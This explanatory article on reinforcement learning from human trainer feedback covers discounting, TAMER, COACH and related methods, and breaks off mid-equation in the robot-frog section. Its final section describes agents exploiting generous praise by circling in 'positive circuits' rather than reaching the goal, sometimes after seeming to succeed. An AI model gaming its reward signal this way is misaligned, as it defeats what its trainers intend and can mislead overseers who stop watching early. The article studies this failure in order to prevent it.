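# How human trainer feedback and impatience shape the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents

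## Reinforcement learning with a human trainer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may steer a simulated car, land a simulated spacecraft or move a robot arm. Usually a programmer writes the rule that turns events into reward, and the agent then practises alone. A person, called the trainer, can also teach the agent by praising and scolding it while it acts, telling it which action to take, picking the better of two clips of its behaviour, or taking over the controls for a while. Unlike a programmed reward, a trainer gets tired, has preferences, and may judge an action before seeing its consequences. All of these traits can affect what the agent learns.

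### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the agent's rule for choosing actions a policy. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, and the agent learns by changing these probabilities. An untrained agent that steers left or right at random has π(left|s) = 0.5 in every state. After training, this probability might be 0.99 in some states and 0.01 in others.

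The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, the reward function, and a discount factor. The model assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. For a car on a hill, the state can be its position and velocity but not its position alone, because a car halfway up may be rolling either way. A program supplies the reward in this model, which is called "task reward" to distinguish it from anything a trainer gives.

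What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. For example, a state might have two actions. Going left ends the task at once with a reward of 2. Going right gives no reward now and 10 one step later, and then the task ends. With γ = 0.9, the return for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so going right is much better. With γ = 0.1, that return is only 1, so going left is better. The two actions are equally good at γ = 0.2. An agent with γ at or near 0 is called myopic because it gives little or no weight to later rewards, and it will always go left here.

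Some tasks break up into episodes that end, like a landing or a game of chess, while others, like running a power plant, continue indefinitely. In a continuing task, the undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, but a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If every episode is sure to end, a programmer can set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

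The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows its present policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy after that. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the example, with γ = 0.9, the action values are 2 for left and 9 for right. An agent that tosses a coin between them has V = 5.5, so going right has an advantage of +3.5 and going left has an advantage of −3.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess to describe the advantage as how much a move gains over the player's habit. The advantage therefore changes when the habit changes. Once the agent has learned to go right every time, V rises to 9 and the advantage of going right falls to 0, although its action value is still 9.

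Agents have to estimate these quantities from experience. In Q-learning, one of the classic methods, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the agent's estimate for "right" is 4 and α is 0.5. It goes right, receives a reward of 0, and arrives in a state whose best action it values at 10. The bracket comes to 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises to 6.5. Over many steps, these corrections spread the effect of a distant reward back to the actions that led to it. The agent must also explore, usually by taking a random action now and then, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries.

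A table of estimates works only for small problems. A simulated spacecraft might report six continuous readings and two on-off signals. Dividing each continuous reading into just ten intervals gives four million states, and with four possible actions the table needs sixteen million entries, most of which the agent would never visit. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate for each action. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the equation for value stays the same, but approximation and random samples replace exact entries. Correcting the network for one state also shifts its estimates for similar states, which lets the agent handle situations it has not met but also spreads wrong lessons. A network can also represent the policy or a trainer's judgement.

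### Three control tasks

Much research on human trainers uses a few small simulated tasks, three of which appear often. They differ in what counts as good performance, especially in whether speed matters.

In the version of *Mountain Car* in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of test tasks, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first move away from the flag, backing up the left-hand slope to gather speed on the way down. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. It loses one point per step, and the episode stops after 200 steps, so reaching the flag in 120 steps scores −120 and failing to reach it scores −200.

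A fast agent in mountain car reaches the flag in few steps, and the task reward measures only this. It doesn't measure stable driving, which would mean reaching the flag from every starting point without needless, sudden changes in throttle. Other versions penalise throttle use. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* lets the agent vary the throttle, subtracts 0.1 times the square of the action from the reward at each step, and adds 100 at the flag. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincar* scores time, reversing and driving forward separately, so researchers can see how much engine use a quick climb takes.

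In the cart pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, each step earns one point, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The longest run therefore scores highest. Because the task has no finish line, "fast" can only describe how promptly the cart corrects a lean. The reward doesn't penalise wobbling, so a pole that swings between 11 degrees left and 11 degrees right earns as much as one that stands still.

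In the lunar lander task, an agent has to balance speed against stability. It receives eight numbers: the craft's two coordinates, its horizontal and vertical velocities, its angle and rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. It can fire the main engine, fire either side engine or do nothing. Under the rules of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the reward at each step is higher the closer the craft is to the pad, the slower it moves and the more level it sits, with 10 points for each leg on the ground. Firing the main engine loses 0.3 points a frame, and firing a side engine loses 0.03. A crash loses 100 points, coming to rest earns 100, and an episode with 200 points or more counts as solved. A fast landing takes few steps, while a stable one is a slow, level descent onto both legs. Diving shortens the flight and saves fuel but risks the crash penalty. Hovering is safe for a time,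 but firing the main engine for 100 frames loses 30 points, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps even if the lander is still in the air.

### Where the trainer enters the loop

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes what the person and the agent each see and send when a person guides an agent. With evaluative feedback, the trainer watches the agent act and sends a signal of approval or disapproval of what it has just done, often a single number such as +1 or −1. The trainer has to be able to judge how well the agent performs a task, such as a landing, which is easier than performing the task.

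What the trainer's signal means to the agent depends on how the programmer has the algorithm interpret it. The signal arrives at the same point in the loop as the task reward, and an algorithm can simply treat it as a reward. In that case γ also sets how far ahead the agent looks for praise. Other algorithms treat the signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", and change the policy directly. Still others treat it as an advantage, which makes sense if trainers grade an agent against its own earlier standard, as they do according to the review in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Praise for going right then fades as going right becomes routine, just as the advantage in the example fell from 3.5 to 0.

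Action advice comes earlier, when the agent is choosing an action. The trainer tells the lander to fire its main engine, and the agent either does so or gives that action a higher probability. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) lists both suggesting an action and forcing it among the ways a teacher can help. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) lists other methods, which turn advice into extra reward or into preferences among actions. Advice carries more information than a scolding, because "main engine" tells the agent which of the lander's four actions to take, while "wrong" only rules one out.

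A trainer who compares clips does not have to follow the agent live. The trainer sees two short pieces of behaviour, one or two seconds long in the work that Zhang and colleagues describe, and picks the better one. A separate program then fits a reward model, a function that scores states and actions so that the preferred clips tend to get higher totals. The agent then runs through the ordinary loop with the reward model in place of the task reward. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) contrasts this two-stage scheme with live correction. The trainer's judgement reaches the agent indirectly, through a reward model that also scores situations no trainer has looked at.

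In an intervention, the trainer takes the controls and chooses the lander's action, which changes the next state and everything the agent experiences from there. *UniIntervene++* (2026) separates the effects of this on where the agent collects its data, which corrective actions it sees carried out, and how much the resulting experience weighs in learning. According to *BEE* (2026), intervention methods differ mainly in when the trainer takes over and what the algorithm does with the data. Some teach the agent to imitate the correction, and others also add it to the store of experience from which the agent learns by reward. In a milder form of intervention, the trainer only blocks a catastrophic action and leaves the agent to find another.

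### Impatient trainers and impatient agents

Impatience in a trainer can mean at least three things. The first is short-sighted judgement, which gives too much weight to what is near in time. In mountain car, a short-sighted trainer scolds the agent for rolling back from the flag, even though it has to roll back to make the climb. The second is a preference for a finished agent that does its job quickly. This need not be short-sighted, since a trainer who has thought through the whole climb may still prefer the 110-step version to the 130-step one. The third is reluctance to wait during training. Taylor and colleagues point out that agents often need a long time to learn because they begin by acting at random, and they count the teacher's stress and engagement among the problems to solve. A trainer may lose patience with slow learning and still have no opinion on how fast a lander should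 descend.

Researchers also use "impatience" for a fourth thing, the agent's discount factor (γ). Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe artificial agents as "made impatient by design" through discounting, and add that the field mostly chooses γ for computational convenience. Their general rule is to wait for as long as a reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it. A reward that grows by 5 per cent a step is worth waiting for at γ = 0.99, because 1.05 × 0.99 is more than 1, but not at γ = 0.9. A programmer sets γ, so it need not match the trainer's own foresight, and a far-sighted trainer may find that the agent is myopic.

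People also discount future rewards differently from an agent with a single γ. A single γ shrinks value by the same proportion at every step, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that this does not match the preferences that researchers have measured in people and animals. Hyperbolic discounting matches them better. Under it, for example, a reward might be worth its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Someone who values money this way takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to them now. If both sums are delayed by another ten days, their values become about 0.9 and 1.25, and the same person prefers to wait for the 15. An agent with a fixed γ never reverses its preference when both rewards are delayed equally.

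Discounting is easily confused with a preference for speed because finding shortest paths is one motive for discounting, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022). Discounting does give the agent a reason to hurry in the continuous mountain car. That task has no penalty for time itself, but at γ = 0.99 the 100 points for reaching the flag are worth 37 at the outset if they come on the hundredth step and 13.5 if they come on the two-hundredth. The ordinary mountain car needs no discounting for this, since the agent loses a point at every step. In cart pole, discounting can favour delay. Gymnasium has an alternative scoring for that task that gives 0 for each step and −1 for a fall. At γ = 0.99, a fall on the tenth step counts as −0.91 and a fall on the two-hundredth as −0.14, so the agent does best to put off the fall for as long as it can.

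Different kinds of impatience in a trainer are hard to tell apart from outside. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats the trainer's knowledge and exhaustion as part of the situation in which feedback arises, so two identical signals may have different causes. A trainer who grabs the lander's controls may be fed up after an hour of crashes, dislike the slow descent, or have seen that this descent was about to end badly.

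## What an agent learns from "good" and "bad"

Even a single number for "good" or "bad" can mean several things. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down and use objects. It had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The trainers used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1 whenever they liked, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. They were told that the rewards were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do. An ordinary Q-learning algorithm with a discount factor of γ = 0.75 treated every reward as an evaluation of what had just happened.

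Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded, but many also used the rewards to give directions. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not progress on the task, so these rewards can only have meant "use this next". Eight trainers gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Q-learning cannot apply a reward to a future action. If Sophie had just put down the spoon when a trainer rewarded the tray, the algorithm raised its estimate for putting down the spoon.

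Trainers also praised much more than they scolded. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers wanted to motivate Sophie, and several trainers said they thought it would learn better from praise. Trainers may also have stopped scolding because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

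Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline as people got used to the task. Many trainers ended up giving about one reward per action. In interviews, trainers said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was working. This pattern suits Q-learning poorly, because it benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

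### TAMER

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. They therefore treated the trainer's signal as a direct label on recent behaviour, which the agent only has to learn to predict, rather than a reward to add up over time. Their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), gives the agent no task reward.

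The algorithm first has to work out which action the trainer meant. In Knox and Stone's mountain car experiment, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. They assumed that each key press was aimed at one recent action, and gave every candidate a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. If f(x) is the probability density of a reaction time of x seconds, an action that lasted from tᵢ to tᵢ₋₁ seconds before the key press gets

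cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

The mountain car agent assigned credit as if all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the trainer presses "good" just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because the assumed reaction time is at least 0.2 seconds. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each, for a total of 1.

Next, the algorithm adjusts a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s. In the original version, the model is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and action. The algorithm averages the features of the recent actions according to their credit, predicts the signal from this average, and corrects the weights in proportion to the error. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer sent 1, the error is 0.8, and a step size of 0.1 changes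 each weight by 0.08 times the average value of its feature. When the trainer sends nothing, the algorithm leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone found that it didn't need random exploration in their tasks, because scolding lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one. Because a TAMER agent chooses only by predicted approval, it is myopic and relies on the trainer for all foresight. A short-sighted trainer can teach the car never to roll back, and the agent can't discover the mistake because it receives no task reward.

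Nineteen people trained mountain car agents with TAMER. Their instructions were to earn the highest task reward by reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two that learned from the task reward through Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. On average, the TAMER agents beat a Sarsa agent tuned for quick results throughout the 20 episodes. They beat a Sarsa agent tuned for all 20 episodes only in the first five, and did about equally well after that. Results depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers beat both Sarsa agents throughout, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for all 20 episodes.

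The gain was larger in Tetris. Nine trainers brought their agents to an average of 65.89 cleared lines by the third game, while one of the better autonomous methods needed about 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but showed no learning for at least their first hundred games.

Eight years later, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that the agent could learn from raw game images. Before anyone trained the agent, they taught part of the network to compress two 160-by-160-pixel images into 100 numbers, so that the trainer's feedback had to adjust only a small network on top. They applied each feedback signal to actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, and stored it so that the agent could learn from it repeatedly. The agent learned from the stored signals every ten steps,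 while trainers pressed a key only about once every 25 steps.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after seven minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. The original TAMER failed to learn the game from images in the same time. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the day, which had only the game's score to learn from, also failed.

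Storing old feedback makes sense only if the trainer would still give the same feedback now. Warnell and colleagues assumed that feedback depends only on the state and the action. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested it.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each move, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding at the low end to praise and treats at the high end, and the midpoint meant "do nothing".

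The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described in the first two episodes. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants saw the same first step and differed only in their experience of the dog.

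| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People praised the dog for a step that improved on its earlier behaviour and scolded it for the same step when it did not. Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two conditions (p < 0.01). The alright and good conditions did not differ significantly, so the results do not show that people are harsher on a dog that had been behaving alright than on one that had been behaving well. Individual responses varied widely in every condition.

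The instructions asked every participant to want a fast dog, and the alright route began with a step off the shortest path, so some of the scolding may reflect this preference for speed. No participants received other instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wanting speed from the effect of knowing the dog's history.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that an advantage models feedback better than a fixed reward does, because the advantage changes with the agent's policy. Suppose the action values at the dog's first step are 1 for heading into the green squares, 2 for the detour and 3 for the shortest route. If the dog nearly always walks through green, V is about 1, so the detour has an advantage of about +1. If the dog nearly always takes the shortest route, V is about 3, so the detour has an advantage of about −1.

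Those signs match the experiment. The fit is worse for the alright dog, which always takes the detour. Its V is 2, so the detour has an advantage of 0, yet participants gave the detour −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing the dog's route with the one they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of value. At each step, the critic's prediction error is an estimate of the advantage of the action taken, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. COACH has no learned critic and uses the trainer's feedback f instead:

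θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy, α is the step size, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that makes action a more probable. Positive feedback moves the weights in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for the agent trying more probable actions more often, which would otherwise lead it to update them more.

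The rule comes from a standard result about policy gradients, which gives the direction of steepest improvement in return as a sum over actions of ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a). The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the same number from every action value in that state leaves the result unchanged. Subtracting V(s) turns the action values into advantages, and a trainer who gives advantages leads the agent to a policy that no small change can improve. This holds only if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The advantage depends on the agent's policy, which in practice the trainer has to guess by watching the agent.

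The same cancellation makes positive bias harmless in theory if it applies equally to every action in a state, rather than only to bad ones. For example, a generous trainer who adds 0.5 to every action's score leaves the average update unchanged, although individual updates become noisier.

A robot that acts 30 times a second needs some way to connect feedback with earlier actions. COACH first shifts each signal back by a fixed delay of d steps to allow for reaction time, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It then spreads the signal over older actions with an eligibility trace, a running record e of recent actions in which older ones fade:

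e ← λe + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1. In the robot trials, each step lasted 33 milliseconds and the delay d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary signals of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action taken one second before the latest one counted about a fifth as much. The trainer could also send +4, which used a λ of 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier kept 83 per cent of its weight. This long trace lets a trainer reward a whole sequence of actions, whereas TAMER divides one unit of credit among possible targets.

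The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. One of the researchers trained it in five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes with COACH. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined several parts. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole approach with +4. The trials show that COACH can work on a real robot, but not how well other people would do with it, because they had a single expert trainer and no numerical scores.

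### When praise fades

When praise fades as a skill becomes routine, COACH still makes the action more probable after weak praise, and makes no change when the trainer is silent. In TAMER, weak praise can lower the agent's prediction of approval, because the reward model treats each signal as the correct score for that behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on the TurtleBot. They trained a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw the ball alone, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. Then they trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one ordinary reward, it immediately drove forward.

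Suppose the model predicts an approval of 10 for staying and 6 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying is far below 10, so the model lowers that prediction. If the correction covers half the error, the new prediction is 5.5, and moving forward now has the higher predicted approval.

The problem arises when praise gets weaker. Less frequent praise of the same strength does no harm in TAMER, because the algorithm ignores silence. A learner that counts silence as a score of zero would be at greater risk, because it would lower its estimate of the trainer's approval whenever a satisfied trainer stayed silent.

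When Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested COACH on harder tasks in the video game Minecraft, where the agent saw only images, the original version sometimes settled so firmly on one repeated action that no amount of feedback could change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* presents their version, Deep COACH, which uses a neural network whose image-processing part is trained beforehand, as in Deep TAMER. Deep COACH also stores short sequences of actions that end in feedback and learns from them repeatedly. Because the policy may have changed since an action was taken, it multiplies each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time.

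Deep COACH also includes an entropy bonus, a term that keeps the probabilities of actions close together, so a few feedback signals are enough to change which action the agent prefers. Arumugam and colleagues added it because they expected trainers to become frustrated if feedback had no visible effect, and to give up if they had to repeat it too often. They didn't measure frustration, so this is an assumption about trainers.

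The Deep COACH agent always takes its most probable action, instead of choosing at random according to its policy, so that trainers can follow its behaviour more easily. But the mathematics behind the update assumes random choice, and so does the cancellation that protects COACH from a trainer who praises every action. Without random choice, that praise keeps strengthening the action that was already most probable.

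In the first Minecraft task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it reliably within a few episodes, but the original COACH did not. In the second task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do this, while Deep TAMER circled with frequent stops and the original COACH moved irregularly. Both deep methods sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few updates, but Deep TAMER sometimes failed to recover at all.

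Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training in each task. Arumugam and colleagues found that most of the feedback in the gold-block task was negative and came early, and that it declined as the agent improved. In Sophie's kitchen, by contrast, trainers mostly praised and gave more feedback over time. The Minecraft trainers were two of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked. They ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how either method would perform with ordinary trainers. The decline in feedback is also weaker evidence than the virtual dog results that feedback depends on the policy, because tired trainers give less feedback too.

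### Newer ways to read the signal

The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* puts TAMER and COACH in different classes. It counts TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement because they use predicted approval in place of the task reward. In COACH, feedback acts directly on the policy's updates and replaces no reward. According to the survey, the proof that COACH converges applies to COACH's own interpretation of feedback and does not guarantee the best policy for a separate task reward. The survey leaves open whether other learning methods become unstable because they treat signals about improvement as fixed rewards.

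Some recent work measures behaviour against an expert instead of the agent's present policy. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a simulated trainer that rates a clip by how far it falls short of what an expert would have achieved. If the expert is fixed, the same action in the same state always gets the same rating, however well the agent has been doing, which is not how participants in the virtual-dog experiment rated. This kind of simulated trainer can test whether an algorithm learns from consistent ratings, but not whether it still learns when a trainer's standards rise.

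In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) look for a part of trainers' feedback that stays valid as their standards change. They used recorded feedback from 50 people who had trained agents with an earlier system, GUIDE, in a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. The trainers had scored the agents continuously, and often gave similar-looking behaviour very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen's explanation is that people reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to go straight for the goal. Inattention could produce the same variation, so their plots don't establish the cause.

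Ji and Chen's method compares only scores that the trainer gave within the same five-second window. Each window holds ten scored moments, which make 45 pairs, and the higher score in each pair marks the better behaviour. Scores that differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range count as a tie. If the trainer's standard rises slowly over ten minutes, it is almost the same for both scores in a pair, so it hardly affects which is higher. Ji and Chen then fit a reward model to the pairs, and the agent keeps learning from this model after the trainer has left.

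With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen got their best results when the reward models of all 50 people voted on each pair. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, these agents beat agents trained on an expert-designed reward. Comparing nearby scores deals with slow drift, and voting also evens out differences between people.

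Old feedback causes a similar problem when trainers send corrections such as "more to the left". D-COACH (a different method from Deep COACH) moves the policy towards a corrected version of the agent's last action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that a stored correction can later push the policy the wrong way, because it referred to an action the agent no longer takes. D-COACH therefore keeps only recent corrections, which makes it learn less efficiently and fit recent experience too closely.

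Such corrections carry more information than a rating of good or bad. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared the two as ways of guiding an agent's exploration. Good-or-bad ratings required five times as many labels to give the same speed-up in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many to reach the same performance when steering a simulated four-legged robot. Programs gave the feedback in these comparisons, so the figures leave out human delay and error.

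Trainers who adapt their feedback to the agent's policy are responding to what they believe that policy is. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to be learning. People still exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing to suit it. Conversely, a robot may update its policy at every step without visibly changing its behaviour for some time. An impatient trainer could then conclude that the feedback isn't working and change it, even though the robot is learning.

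A robot's appearance may also affect how much people praise it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Each person saw the robot with a plain face and with a cute one, and half of the recordings for each face showed failures. On average, people gave the plain robot 1.71 positive signals for every negative one, and the cute robot 2.65. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), so the effect of cuteness remains uncertain, but the robot received more praise than criticism with either face.

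Eggers and colleagues then changed TAMER to allow for over-generous trainers. Their version compares the trainer's praise with the task reward and, if too much praise goes to poor actions, randomly turns some of it into criticism. This is meant to get agents out of positive circuits, loops of behaviour that keep earning praise without reaching the goal. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The modified version did better but did not reach a positive score within ten episodes. It also needs a programmed task reward, and TAMER was originally attractive because it didn't need one.

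## Why praise can keep an agent from its goal

In an episodic task, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and so does the trainer's praise. An agent that takes future praise into account may therefore collect more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. In six experiments, they examine how the problem depends on the discount factor and what a programmer can do about it.

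### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

Knox and Stone's example is a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step, after subtracting any scolding along the way. At γ = 0.99, the return for going round it forever is

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

Suppose the goal is 19 steps away and the trainer gives +1 for every step towards it. The trip earns twice as much reward per step as the loop, but the rewards stop at the goal, so at γ = 0.99 its return is only 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁸, or about 17.4. To raise that return above the loop's 50, the trainer would have to give about 40 for the last step. At γ = 1, no finite reward for the last step is large enough, because the loop's return has no limit.

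A lower discount factor makes the loop less attractive. For an agent next to the goal to enter it rather than stay on the loop, the reward for entering must exceed 50 at γ = 0.99, 5 at γ = 0.9, about 1.7 at γ = 0.7 and 0.5 at γ = 0.

The ordinary mountain car reward has no positive circuits, because the agent loses a point at every step. In cart pole, the trainer wants the agent to repeat a loop that earns praise for holding the pole up. Lunar lander is riskier, because a trainer who praises a steady hover gives a far-sighted agent a reason never to land.

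Researchers already knew that programmed rewards could create positive circuits. Knox and Stone connected these circuits to human trainers' tendency to be generous with reward. They added up the rewards that 27 people had given Tetris agents and 19 people had given mountain car agents. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

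Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without identifying it. Programmers who write a reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, but in five of six earlier projects with human trainers, including the one with Sophie, γ was between 0.7 and 0.9. The sixth used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13 per cent of its weight.

### Nineteen trainers and a circling car

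Knox and Stone first used recorded feedback to test the effect of the discount factor, γ. They took the reward models of the 19 people who had trained mountain car agents with TAMER, and used each model's predictions as the reward for a new agent. This agent learned by a version of Sarsa that looks ahead up to three steps. It practised for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 values of γ between 0 and 1, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the flag.

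All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99, with no car reaching the flag in the last 500 episodes. Yet with every model, the agents collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five kept repeating roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

The agents at γ = 1 initially drove well for a varying number of episodes, but their performance collapsed quickly once they had learned how much reward the circuit brought. A trainer who stopped watching early could have thought such an agent had succeeded.

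But the 19 people had trained myopic agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently. To find out, Knox and Stone had people train agents live at different discount factors.

### The robot frog

The live experiment used a maze of 30 cells, in which a simulated robot frog called Kermitbot had to find water. The shortest route took 19 moves, at about 0.8 seconds each. Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. One key sent a reward of +1 and another sent −1, and trainers could press a key rapidly to send a stronger signal. Trainers first steered the robot to the water themselves, then practised training it, and then began the real session. The session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

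Trainers were told to teach the robot to find the water "as fast as possible", and were promised 25 per cent more pay if their robot ranked in the top half for speed. As in the virtual-dog experiment, all trainers therefore had a reason to prefer speed, so we can't tell from the results whether this preference changed how much they praised.

The robot learned with an algorithm called VI-TAMER. It uses TAMER to fit the reward model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's approval, and then works out the value of each cell by a standard method called value iteration:

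V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

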